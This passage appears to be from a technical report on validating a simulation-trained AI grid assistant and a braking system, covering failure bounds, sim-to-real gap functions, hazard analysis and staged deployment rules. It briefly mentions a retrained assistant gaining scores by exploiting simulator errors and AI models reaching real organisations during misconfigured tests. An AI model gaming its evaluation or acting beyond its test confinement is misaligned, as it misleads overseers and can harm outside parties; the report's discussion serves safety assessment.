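False clearances might instead occur only in certain kinds of case, which is the idea behind SimVerity's risk classes. Suppose the developers believe that false clearances occur only in new switching arrangements, which make up 2% of cases. If they run all 60 real trials on such cases and none fails, the limit for the whole profile is about 0.16%. A false clearance in any other kind of case would refute the belief. Confirming it by trials alone is much harder, because showing that the other cases add less than 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials. Most of the support would have to come from an engineering explanation of what causes false clearances.

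There is some evidence that a few real runs can reveal where a simulator goes wrong. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) describes a method that predicts the conditions in which a robot arm and a small racing car will fail. Predictors based on simulation alone were 11% and 36% accurate in the two tests. Adding limited data from the real machines raised accuracy to 89% and 100%. These two examples suggest that the failures a simulator misses can follow a pattern, but they can't show how many failures such a predictor would miss on a power grid.

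Developers can choose the real trials they expect to learn most from. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies ways to choose up to 100 real robot trials from many combinations of camera position, table height and object position. Using a simulator to make that choice is risky, because the chosen trials may miss failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce. For tests of automated vehicles, *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) warns against relying on a single approximate model of the vehicle, which may differ too much from the vehicle under test, and combines several models instead.

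### Carrying a proof across a measured gap

Gap-function methods bound how far a system can depart from a mathematical model at each step, so that engineers can extend a proof about the model to the system. In the line-temperature proof, for example, a modelled line that starts at 85 °C or below is at most 82.5 °C one step later, and it becomes dangerous above 90 °C. If measurements show that the real line never ends a step more than 2 °C hotter than the model predicts, it is at most 84.5 °C after one step. That is below 85 °C, so the same argument applies to every later step and the real line is safe. With a gap of 6 °C, the line could reach 88.5 °C after one step and 90.25 °C after two, and the proof would fail.

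The size of the gap usually varies with the situation. A gap function γ(x, u) gives a separate limit for each state *x* and input *u*, so engineers don't have to apply the worst gap everywhere. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, extend the idea to systems that behave slightly differently each time. If f(x, u) is the model's next state and f̂(x, u, w) is the next state with random influences *w*, they look for a function that satisfies

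$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_w[\hat f(x,u,w)] - f(x,u)\,\big| \;\le\; \gamma(x,u)$$

They find it in four steps:

1. They choose sample states so close together that every possible state is near one of them.
2. For each sample state and each permitted input, they run the model once and the random system many times, and record the difference between the model's result and the average.
3. They fit a function that lies above all the recorded differences but is otherwise as low as possible.
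4. They raise it to allow for random error in the averages and for states between the samples. The second allowance requires a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next.

The "random system" in this study is a detailed simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality. They measure the gap between this simulator and a simple set of equations. Their guarantee therefore covers only the detailed simulator, and they leave measuring the gap to the real world for future work.

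One test of the method used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. The robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on an earlier, non-random gap function collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours, with 1,000 repeats for each pair of state and input. In a second test, a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator had to stay within a set range, and data collection took 0.4 hours. The reported guarantees are about 96% for the robot and 93.8% for the pendulum.

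Several of the published numbers for the robot are inconsistent. The stated spacing would require nearly five million sample states, which with 441 inputs and 1,000 repeats comes to about two trillion simulated steps, far too many for one desktop computer to run in 8.7 hours. The gap function allows a position error of about 0.11 per step, but the robot can move only 0.01 per step, so no controller could correct errors that large. The team's formula, applied to the variances they list, gives a guarantee of about 57%, not 96%. The collision counts don't depend on these numbers, and the zero-failure bound applied to them gives the new controller a collision probability of at most about 0.3% from that starting point in Gazebo.

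Even a correct guarantee of this kind applies only to the average path. If a robot hits the left wall of a corridor in half its runs and the right wall in the other half, its average path runs down the middle. The grid assistant could likewise keep a line at 95% of its limit on average but overload it in one case out of ten. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to extend the method to individual paths.

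*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) compares a simulator directly with the real machine. It uses the largest gap in N randomly chosen comparisons as an estimate of the upper limit on the gap. A new comparison will stay within this limit with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For 60 comparisons and 95% confidence, ε is 4.9%, the same figure as before. A comparison can be a single step instead of a whole trial, so the data come in faster, but the formula requires independent comparisons and the steps of one trial usually resemble each other. The result also holds only for states drawn from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A controller that leads the machine into unusual states may leave that distribution.

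### Trials from the wrong conditions

All these methods use real trials to estimate the simulator's error, and they fail if the conditions in the trials differ from those in operation. A grid operator is likely to allow the first trials on quiet days with plenty of spare capacity, when a bad recommendation would do little harm. Suppose all 50 paired trials of the early version took place on such days, and that the real success rate is 16 points below the simulated one on quiet days but 40 points below it in storms. If storms account for 20% of overloads, the average difference is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 40 = 20.8 points. The developers, who subtract only 16 points, report a success rate of 74% when the true rate is about 69%. More trials on quiet days would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

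Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for a known difference between trial and operating conditions by weighting the trials, as in importance sampling. For this to work, the developers must know how common storms are in operation and in the trials, and the assistant must perform in a trial storm as it would in any other. Weighting cannot help if none of the trials took place in a storm. Gap functions have the same weakness, since a limit measured in calm weather may not hold in a storm.

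### Changes after testing

If the developers retrain the early version after the 50 paired trials, they need new real trials to measure its real success rate, because the 16-point gap came from mistakes in the old version that did not show up in simulation. Suppose retraining raises the simulated success rate from 90% to 97%. Subtracting the same 16 points would give 81%, but the retrained assistant may have gained its extra seven points by exploiting errors in the simulator. Its real success rate could then still be 74%, or lower, and the gap would have grown to at least 23 points.

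A change to the simulator is less of a problem, because the 50 real outcomes still come from the same assistant. The developers can repeat the 50 cases in the new simulator and calculate a new correction without running more trials on the grid, provided they did not use those outcomes to improve the simulator.

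## Whether the analysis of consequences can be deferred

Few people would object to one failure a year from the grid assistant if it only wasted an operator's time, but nobody would accept that rate if each failure could black out a city. Consequence analysis shows which case applies, but developers of a simulation-only system have an obvious reason to defer it, because the system cannot harm anyone until it leaves simulation.

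### What the European checklist asks

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, is a questionnaire that organisations can use to assess their own AI systems. Its first question on reliability is whether the system could "cause critical, adversarial, or damaging consequences (e.g. pertaining to human safety)" if its reliability or reproducibility is low. The next is whether the developers have "verification and validation methods and documentation (e.g. logging)" for evaluating and ensuring both qualities.

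Another set of ALTAI questions, on general safety, covers whether developers have defined how critical the possible consequences of faults are, and whether they have aligned "the reliability/testing requirements to the appropriate levels of stability and reliability". ALTAI doesn't give those levels, so developers have to work them out, and they can't do that without some idea of what a failure would cause.

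ALTAI is meant for systems in development as well as in use. But the expert group lets organisations pick the elements relevant to their system, so a team whose system exists only in a simulator could argue that the question about damaging consequences isn't relevant yet. ALTAI's wording neither requires nor rules out a delay.

Infrastructure operators in AI4REALNET, the EU project on grids, railways and air traffic, have answered the questionnaire for specific use cases in all three domains, and *Application of the ALTAI tool to power grids* presents their responses. The project has also adapted the questionnaire for the design phase. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) turns its self-assessment questions into design requirements. For the grid assistant, the question about low reliability might become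 a requirement that no recommendation may leave a town dependent on a single line. Developers can build and test to a requirement like that, which they cannot do with a "yes" in a questionnaire.

Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system that exists only in simulation, in their 2021 study. They imagined a supplier, Company X, that would develop SMIRK into a product through three further versions. Most of their answers on reliability are therefore plans:

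- Company X must set up processes to verify and validate reliability continuously, with comprehensive logging.
- If the safety cage rejects a camera image, SMIRK asks the driver to take over.
- The safety cage also deals with results that have low confidence.
- Safety certification will cover the testing of the fallback plan.

Their answer to the question about damaging consequences describes processes but no consequences. Elsewhere in the study, they write that sudden, unprovoked braking at high speed on a highway could be disastrous. They also held a workshop on hazards and concluded that false braking was a greater danger than a missed pedestrian. A driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone, but can't stop the car behind from hitting theirs if SMIRK brakes for nothing.

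In the later safety case, the safety cage reduced false detections but made the system miss many more pedestrians. That is an improvement only if false braking is much worse than a miss, so the team could not have used test results alone to decide whether to add the cage.

Some of the other answers support deferring the analysis. The simulator-only version of SMIRK raises no privacy concerns because its training images are all synthetic, but later versions trained on images of real streets do. Borg and colleagues found that ALTAI often reads like a checklist for a finished product, and they recommend separate variants for the conceptual, development and operational phases.

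### The argument for waiting

Someone who wants to defer the whole consequence analysis could argue as follows:

1. Risk requires a possible harm.
2. A system confined to simulation cannot cause harm.
3. How severe its failures would be in operation depends on its role there, which nobody has fixed yet.
4. The developers can do the analysis just before operation and lose nothing by waiting.

If all four premises are true, an early analysis would be partly guesswork and partly wasted. Many research systems, including SMIRK, are never meant to be used outside the simulator, so a full study of the injuries SMIRK would cause on real roads would serve little purpose.

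### Harm from decisions based on simulated results

The claim that risk requires a possible harm is hard to dispute. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines risk by combining the severity of a harm, the probability of exposure to it and the driver's ability to control the situation, so there is no risk to rate without a possible harm. But the harm doesn't have to come from the system's own actions.

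Suppose a grid company plans a new line to relieve a congested region. Its managers read about the assistant's 10,000 cases without a failure and postpone the line for five years, expecting the assistant to manage the overloads. The assistant then does badly in its first real trials. The region now has neither the line nor a working assistant, even though the assistant has never operated a switch.

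The developers could have foreseen this harm. NASA's standard for simulations, for example, calls for an assessment of how bad a wrong decision based on a model would be, even if the model never controls anything. A defender of deferral can reply that the managers caused the harm by reading too much into a simulation, and that the same could happen with any computer model. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't remove the harm.

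How much it matters if the analysis of consequences is deferred depends on who uses the results. If a student trains an agent on a small standard grid and no company will base a decision on it, the risk of a bad decision is no reason to start the analysis. If a grid company has paid for the work to help it decide what to build, the analysis should at least cover that decision.

### Whether the system is really confined

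A system in a simulator cannot cause harm through its own actions as long as it has no way to act outside the simulator. The grid assistant meets this condition almost by construction, because its only output is a choice among actions that Grid2Op defines, and Grid2Op carries them out on simulated equipment.

Other systems have more ways to act on the outside world. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests. Defenders of deferral can rightly answer that a program that can use a network is very different from one that picks a substation setting from a list. Confinement therefore depends on a system's connections, which its developers have to check by listing every file, network and device that the program can write to. This would take an afternoon for the grid assistant and longer for an assistant in a digital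 twin, which has a live connection to a real grid.

A system can also leave simulation without its developers deciding that it should. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, AI4REALNET plans to place selected results, including reinforcement-learning agents for decision support, in the open-source projects of LF Energy. AI4REALNET intends its assistant to leave simulation and is also working to transfer it to real operation. But if the developers of the hypothetical assistant published it purely as research, a utility unknown to them could connect it to live measurements.

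Even if the utility would then be responsible for its own analysis, as the defender might say, it would not know what the developers know, for instance that they trained the assistant only with complete measurements. The developers can pass this on by publishing a short list of known hazards and limits with the software.

### A role that nobody has fixed yet

The claim that severity depends on a role still to be decided has good support. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three ways of dividing the work between an operator and an AI system:

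- **AI-assisted full human control.** The system gathers information and may suggest decisions, and the operator carries out every action.
- **Joint decision-making.** The system and the operator can each observe, decide and act, and each has to know what the other is doing.
- **Full AI-based control.** The operator assigns tasks to functions that run by themselves, and steps in if something goes wrong.

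The same bad recommendation can have very different effects in these roles. An operator who checks each recommendation might reject it in seconds, but under full AI-based control it could take effect before anyone sees it. Projects may keep several roles under consideration for years. For example, Mussi and colleagues, writing for AI4REALNET, propose research on both hybrid models, in which people and AI learn together, and autonomous systems under human supervision.

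SMIRK's hazard ranking also depends on the car having a driver. False braking is the main hazard because a driver can brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK fails to detect. In a driverless car, missing a pedestrian would probably be the worse error. Even with a driver, the ranking depends on the driver paying attention. SMIRK uses its camera when a collision is less than four seconds away, so a driver alerted to take over has less than four seconds to react. Drivers who have come to rely on SMIRK might need longer.

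Early analysis is still possible. Developers should list both false braking and missed pedestrians as hazards for either kind of car, and only their order changes. The causes of harm on a power grid are also known. Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out that congestion can set off cascading failures, in which lines disconnect one after another, and lead to a large blackout. Developers can record this hazard before they know who will operate the controls.

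The assistant's role is also rarely completely undefined. To train the assistant, its developers had to decide what it observes, which actions it can recommend and what counts as success. AI4REALNET's *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures* gives formal specifications of use cases that replicate real operating scenarios with human operators. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains that the EU's AI Act can class a system as high-risk because its provider *intends* it as a safety component.

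A defender of deferral can accept all this and still object to estimating severity early. An estimate of how many people would lose power, made before anyone has chosen a grid, would be little more than a guess, and people might keep quoting it long after the facts had changed. This objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to listing the hazards.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues use a method from disaster management that helps to separate the two by dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a flood, these are the rising water, the people in its path and how badly the water would affect them. For the grid assistant, a hazard might be a recommendation to split a substation in the wrong place. Exposure would be the customers supplied through that substation, and vulnerability would depend on whether, say, a hospital among them had its own generator. The developers can identify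 the hazard from the assistant's list of actions, but they need a particular grid to estimate exposure and vulnerability.

### Deriving a reliability target from consequences

If developers defer the analysis of consequences, they won't know how reliable the system has to be, or therefore how much testing is enough. Indicators alone can't establish this. CORDIS lists robustness, transparency, explainability and usability among the qualities that AI4REALNET's indicators cover, but developers can't judge from a measurement of robustness whether a system is robust enough until someone has set a threshold.

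Suppose that the assistant will handle ten overloads a day, and that the grid operator will accept at most one serious outcome in ten years, on average. Ten years contain 36,500 cases. If *p* is the probability of failure per case and *s* is the share of failures that turn out to be serious, the expected number of serious outcomes is 36,500 × p × s. For this to be at most one,

$$p \le \frac{1}{36{,}500 \times s}$$

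If one failure in ten is serious, *p* can be at most 0.00027. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3/p cases without a failure, or 10,900. The other rows of the table follow in the same way:

| Share of failures that are serious | Tolerable failure probability | Failure-free cases needed | Time to collect them on a real grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0027 | 1,100 | under 4 months |
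| 1 in 10 | 0.00027 | 10,900 | 3 years |
| All | 0.000027 | 109,000 | 30 years |

The assistant's 10,000 clean cases could therefore be nine times as many as it needs, slightly too few, or less than a tenth of what it needs, and nothing in the simulator determines which. These numbers also assume that simulation matches reality.

The number of clean cases needed also depends on how the target is worded. An average of one serious outcome in ten years leaves a 63% chance of at least one in any decade. An operator who wants a 95% chance of none needs a failure probability about twenty times lower. If one in ten failures is serious, the developers would then need about 213,000 clean cases instead of 10,900. Choosing between these targets is a judgement about acceptable harm, which the operator or a regulator has to make.

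The defender can fairly reply that the share of serious failures, *s*, depends on the role, so before the role is fixed, the developers would have to base the target on a guess. But they can instead calculate the largest *s* for which their test record meets the target. Ten thousand clean cases limit the failure probability to 0.0003, which satisfies the target as long as *s* is no more than about 9%. The developers can then report that, if simulation matches reality, the record is sufficient for any role in which at most about 9% of failures are serious. They can say this without knowing the role, provided they have defined "serious" and specified which outcomes count as failures.

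### What a late analysis costs

Developers who learn late that they need more simulated cases can usually run them. At one second per case, 109,000 cases take about 30 hours on one processor, or 18 minutes on a hundred. If the assistant has not changed in the meantime, they lose almost nothing in this part of the work by deferring the analysis of consequences.

Other late discoveries are harder to correct. Suppose the analysis shows that some recommendations clear the overload but leave a hospital dependent on one ageing line. The reward never penalised this, so the assistant may do it often. The developers can search their stored runs for such cases, but they have to change the reward and retrain the assistant to correct the behaviour. The 10,000 clean cases would then no longer count as evidence for the retrained assistant.

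The analysis can also show that the simulator is unsuitable. If the most serious outcome is voltage collapse, a fast solver that ignores reactive power can't represent it. The developers then have to choose another solver, validate it and probably retrain the assistant.

The basic design may turn out to be unsuitable too. If every failure is serious, it would take 30 years to show by real trials alone that the assistant meets the target. It might be better to add a simple, separate program that checks each recommendation and blocks dangerous ones. If this checker stopped nine serious failures in ten, and the failures it stopped did no harm, the number of clean cases needed would fall from 109,000 to 10,900. Such a checker is easier to plan for at the start than to add to a finished assistant.

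A defender of deferral can still say that these drawbacks affect only systems that go into operation, whereas early analysis takes work for every system. Suppose, for illustration, that a hazard list takes three working days and a detailed study of consequences takes 100. One system in five goes into operation, and half of those would need 60 days of rework if nobody had made a list. If the list prevents that rework, it saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 days per system, twice the three days it takes. Doing the detailed study early for every system would waste an average of 80 days per system, because four in five never go into operation. With these figures, the developers should make the list now and leave the study until later.

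Deferring the analysis also assumes that someone will finish it before operation, which doesn't always happen in practice. GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room, suggests several plans for avoiding congestion over the next 24 hours, and operators decide what to do. When it was already in use there, Leyli-abadi and colleagues described a comprehensive risk assessment as a "fundamental first step" towards its long-term integration and reported that it still needed ways to quantify its reliability. Some thought had gone into its risks, since leaving all actions to the operators is a precaution, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the tool to be proven before it takes on a larger role.

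### Standards that begin with hazards

In established safety practice, engineers analyse hazards near the start of development. Under ISO 26262, they do this in the concept phase, before they design the system in detail. They rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, and the combined ratings give an integrity level from A to D, which sets how rigorous the later work has to be. An event with the worst rating on all three scales gets level D, but if it were one class easier for drivers to control, it would get level C. The level depends on judgements about drivers and roads, which the engineers revise as they learn more.

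MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, follows a similar order. Engineers identify hazards, assess their risk, choose measures to reduce it and then verify that the measures work. One of the standard's tasks is to draw up a preliminary hazard list early in development. According to the standard, the probability of software failure is very hard to determine, so engineers instead combine the severity of the possible accident with how much control the software has, from full autonomy to merely informing an operator. The result determines how thoroughly they must develop and test the software. The developers of the grid assistant could classify each of the three roles this way to see how much more work each would require.

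Under the AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, the assessor starts each dimension, including reliability, by rating the application's need for protection. The rating is low, medium or high, depending on the damage a malfunction could do. If it is low, the assessor can justify that rating and skip the detailed analysis, so considering consequences early can save work.

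Electric utilities can apply the same idea before they choose an AI system. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) sorts AI uses by technological readiness and by four levels of consequence, from low to highest, and a utility picks a use that fits its needs and its tolerance for risk. These ratings cover types of use, so they can't replace an analysis of a particular control room, but they show that a rough judgement of consequences is possible very early.

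Standards such as ISO 26262 and MIL-STD-882 are for products that people intend to use, so a research prototype has no duty to follow them. The existence of a standard also doesn't prove that its order of work is best for every project. SMIRK is a useful test because it is a prototype that will never enter a real car. Its team still held a hazard workshop, and learned from it which of two kinds of error mattered more.

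### What can wait and what cannot

Detailed estimates of severity and exposure can wait. They depend on which grid the assistant will be used on, how many customers each line supplies, which of them have backup power and how much authority the assistant will have. Developers who made these estimates today would have to redo them once they knew these details.

A first list of hazards cannot wait, because it shows what the simulated tests leave out. The developers of the grid assistant could draw one up in a meeting with two or three experienced operators:

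| What could go wrong | How it could cause harm | Does the 10,000-case record count it as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation leaves a line overloaded | The line disconnects and its load moves to others, which may also disconnect | Yes |
| The recommendation clears the overload but cuts far more wind output than necessary | High costs, and possibly a shortage of power later in the day | No |
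| The recommendation clears the overload but leaves a town on a single line | The next fault on that line cuts off the town | No |
| The recommendation arrives too late | Automatic protection disconnects the line while the operator is waiting | No, because the simulator applies each action at once |
| The operator misunderstands the recommendation | Someone opens the wrong connection | No, because the simulator has no operator |

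The table does not estimate severity, but it shows that the assistant's 10,000 cases without a failure tested for only one of the five hazards. The developers could add the next two to their definition of failure without changing the simulator, by setting a limit on curtailment and checking what would happen if one more line failed. Testing for the other two, delay and misunderstanding, requires a different simulator or real people.

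The definition of failure can't wait either, because the reward, the test results and any later comparison with a real grid all depend on it. The definition can change as the developers learn more, but they should expect to repeat some of the training and testing each time. They can repeat less of this work by storing the full record of every simulated run, including the flows on all lines, the actions taken and the pass or fail result. They can then re-score old runs under a new definition if the assistant has not changed.

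Finally, a deferral needs a stated end. "Before operation" is too vague, because publishing the program or trying it in a control room can blur when operation begins. The developers should write down which event will end the deferral, who will then do the analysis and who can stop the project until it is done. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026) offers a model by dividing the development of AI for power systems into requirement specification, offline development and supervised online operation, with criteria that allow or prohibit each move to the next stage. For the grid assistant, one criterion for leaving the offline stage could be a finished estimate of the share of failures that would be serious in its chosen role. If the estimate exceeded 9%, the 10,000 clean cases would no longer be enough, and the assistant would stay in the simulator for more tests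 or a change of design.

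## What evidence is added between simulation and operation

After simulation, the grid assistant's developers can introduce real conditions in stages. They can connect it to real equipment, then to recorded measurements, then to live ones, and only later let anyone act on its advice. Each stage provides evidence that more simulated cases could not.

### Real equipment connected to a simulator

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a real device to a simulator so that each responds to the other. For the grid assistant, the device could be a protection relay. An amplifier feeds it the current that the simulator calculates for a line, and if the relay trips, the simulator disconnects that line. Engineers can connect real software the same way, such as the program that collects measurements for the control room.

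The simulator can no longer pause while the assistant computes, because the relay runs in real time. Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps, so the engineers would need another simulator that runs in real time and would have to establish its credibility separately.

Tests like these are good at finding errors in how two systems connect. For example, if Grid2Op counted power leaving a substation as positive and the control room's software counted it as negative, the assistant would get the direction of every flow wrong. This error could not have shown up in the assistant's 10,000 simulated cases, but it probably would in the first hour on the test bench.

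The tests also provide evidence about late recommendations, one of the hazards that the simulated record leaves out. If the engineers run 300 cases on the control room's own computer under its normal load, and the assistant answers on time in all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of late answers is 1%. This result applies only to the assistant and its equipment. The grid and the mix of cases are still simulated, so a wrong reactance would cause the same false clearances as before.

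### Replay of recorded operations

In a replay, developers feed the assistant measurements recorded by a control room. The test then includes frozen meters, missing values and the real mix of weather and outages. At ten overloads a day, one year of records contains 3,650 cases, and the developers can use these to estimate the operational profile without relying on their simulator.

A replay can also expose some failures. Suppose a measurement is missing in 73 of the 3,650 cases, and in nine of those the assistant recommends reconnecting a line that was out for repair. Those nine recommendations are wrong regardless of how the grid would have responded.

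For most other recommendations, the response of the grid is exactly what matters, and the records contain it only for the actions that operators took. Suppose the assistant recommends the same action as the operators in 2,190 cases, and that action cleared the overload every time. In the remaining 1,460 cases it recommends something else, and nobody knows what would have happened. If *m* is the share of cases in which the two agree, and *s* is the success rate in those cases, the assistant's overall success rate R lies in the range

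$$m s \;\le\; R \;\le\; m s + (1-m)$$

Here *m* is 0.6 and *s* is 1, so R could be anything from 60% to 100%. Ten years of records would not narrow that range. It is narrow only if the assistant nearly always copies the operators, and then the assistant adds little.

Developers can sometimes use evidence from similar cases in which an operator took the action that the assistant now recommends. But the records contain little or no evidence about actions that operators rarely or never took, and a world model trained on those records has the same gap.

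A replay also stops matching the assistant's actions after the first step. If the assistant opens a connection at 14:00, the measurements recorded at 14:05 come from a grid in which that connection was still closed. In a driving replay, a recorded pedestrian keeps walking the same way whether or not the car brakes. Developers can either stop after one recommendation or use a simulator to calculate what happens next. Starting the calculation from a real situation is useful, but the result still depends on the simulator.

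### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the assistant receives live measurements and logs its recommendations, but nobody acts on them. Live data can be worse than archived data, because someone may have corrected the archive or filled its gaps. If the developers freeze the assistant before shadow operation begins, they also cannot have adjusted it to pass the shadow cases, which have not happened yet. In 90 days they would collect about 900 overloads. If the assistant answered on time in all of them, the upper limit on late answers in real conditions would be about 0.33%.

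The grid still responds only to what the operators do. When the assistant recommends a different action, the effect of that action is as unknown as in a replay, and the same formula applies.

Shadow operation is much better at testing forecasts. If the assistant warns that a line will overload in an hour, the developers can check an hour later whether it did. They need to exclude only the cases in which an operator stepped in to prevent the overload. With a braking system like SMIRK, shadow operation could reveal false braking more easily than failures to stop in time. If the software would have braked, but the driver carried on without slowing or swerving and hit nothing, the braking was almost certainly unnecessary. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian, however, the developers can't tell whether the software would have stopped the car in time. They could therefore test for false braking,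 the hazard that worried SMIRK's team most, without letting the software control the brakes.

### Supervised trials

In a supervised trial, operators interpret the assistant's recommendations and decide whether to carry them out. The grid now responds to the recommendations they accept. If the developers also simulate each action from the same starting state, they obtain a paired trial.

The trial results reflect the combined performance of the assistant and the operators. Suppose the assistant makes 300 recommendations. The operators carry out 240, all of which clear the overload, and reject 60. The zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of about 1.25% on the failure rate among accepted recommendations. The assistant's own failure rate in the trial could be anywhere from zero, if none of the rejected recommendations would have failed, to 20%, if all of them would have. The developers should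 therefore record why operators rejected each recommendation, and simulate the rejected ones.

Operators who know they are in a trial are likely to check the assistant's recommendations carefully. After a year of good advice they may check less, and more bad recommendations could get through even if the assistant has not changed. A trial of a few weeks on the real grid cannot show this effect, but the developers can measure it in a training room by mixing wrong recommendations in with the right ones.

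### Limited operation and continued monitoring

Limited operation is routine use within narrow operating conditions. The assistant might work in one region, with at most one line out of service, and be allowed only to shift up to 50 MW of production. Months of ordinary use add evidence about the effects of neighbouring operators' reactions, equipment wear and staff shift changes. If six overloads a day fall within these limits, 100 days provide 600 cases. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5%, but only for those conditions. Allowing two-line outages would need separate evidence.

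Monitoring has to continue because the grid and its operators change. Waiting for failures is a slow way to notice a change. Suppose new equipment raises the assistant's failure probability per overload from 0.0003 to 0.003. At ten overloads a day, the first failure would come after 33 days on average, and the developers would have to wait 100 days for a 95% chance of seeing one.

They can notice the change much sooner by comparing predicted and measured loads after every action. Suppose the differences normally average zero, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the new equipment makes real loads three points higher than predicted, the average of ten independent cases will probably show it. That takes one day, and no line needs to overload first.

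### Events that end the deferral

The hazard list is enough for bench tests and replays, as long as the bench has no connection to the real grid. Three later events call for the parts of the consequence analysis that the developers have put off:

| Event | What could now cause harm | What the analysis has to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant receives live data | The connection disturbs control-room systems, or managers act on the shadow results | What the assistant can write to, who sees its log and which decisions the log could influence |
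| An operator sees its advice | The operator carries out a bad recommendation | How severe a failure would be on this grid, whom it would affect and how long the operator has to catch it |
| It controls equipment | A bad action takes effect before anyone has checked it | The same estimates without the operator's check, how quickly someone can reverse an action and who can switch the assistant off |

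An analysis made for the second event does not automatically apply to the third. Suppose 20% of the assistant's failures would be serious if nobody intervened, but operators catch nine in ten of those in time. Then only 2% of failures are serious with an operator, and the earlier target of one serious outcome in ten years allows a failure probability of 0.0014, compared with 0.00014 without an operator. The assistant's simulated record supports a limit of 0.0003, which would be low enough with an operator but not without one, even if the simulator were perfect.

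### The UN rules on automated driving

Road vehicle regulators have had to decide how to combine evidence from several of these stages. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the texts cover systems that can perform the entire driving task within stated operating conditions. SMIRK would fall outside them because it performs only emergency braking.

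The two texts share a technical foundation but differ in legal force. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country decides whether and how to write into its own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote with the support of twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, while three abstained. A party that finds it cannot adopt such a regulation has to notify the forum in writing and give the reason, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. (NHTSA is the US road-safety agency.)

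The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. It was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties on 30 July, and they have six months from then to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, had expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote.

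Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its system is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. By Kalra and Paddock's calculations, nobody could show this before release by counting deaths. Instead, the manufacturer submits a safety case. It also needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through use on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the management system is subject to audit.

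Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on these two elements and on monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Under this approach, a manufacturer cannot simply tune its software to a fixed list of tests, but the outcome depends heavily on how well the assessors can judge an argument.

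The evidence comes from virtual tests, track tests and tests on real roads. Manufacturers have to demonstrate the credibility of all three. This is reasonable because a track is also a model of a road, with staged pedestrians and chosen weather. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the last amendments to the global text requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

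Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several paragraphs of Regulation 185 under which assessors judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. The safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD (operational design domain) means the conditions the system is designed to operate in. This wording appears to let the manufacturer choose the targets, subject to the assessor's agreement. Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, and its claim that miles driven are not evidence goes further than the paragraphs it quotes.

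When a coverage figure combines road tests and simulation, a manufacturer could raise it by filling gaps in its road tests with simulated cases, even if the simulation of those cases is inaccurate. Assessors therefore have to check separately that the simulator is credible in the situations where it provides the only evidence.

After release, manufacturers must monitor performance and report critical and significant occurrences. Cars must also record safety-relevant data, and GlobalAutoRegs lists mandatory images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If engineers can reconstruct the event in their simulator, each recording could serve as a paired trial and might provide the first evidence of an unforeseen kind of false clearance.

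The forum may adopt the guidance on how to interpret both texts in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so Regulation 185 could be in force for about two months before the guidance is final. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, regards the rules as "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" and not as final proof that the technology is safe.

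### The EU AI Act

The grid assistant could fall under the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. Developers who train and test the assistant only in Grid2Op therefore have no duty under the Act to analyse its consequences. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

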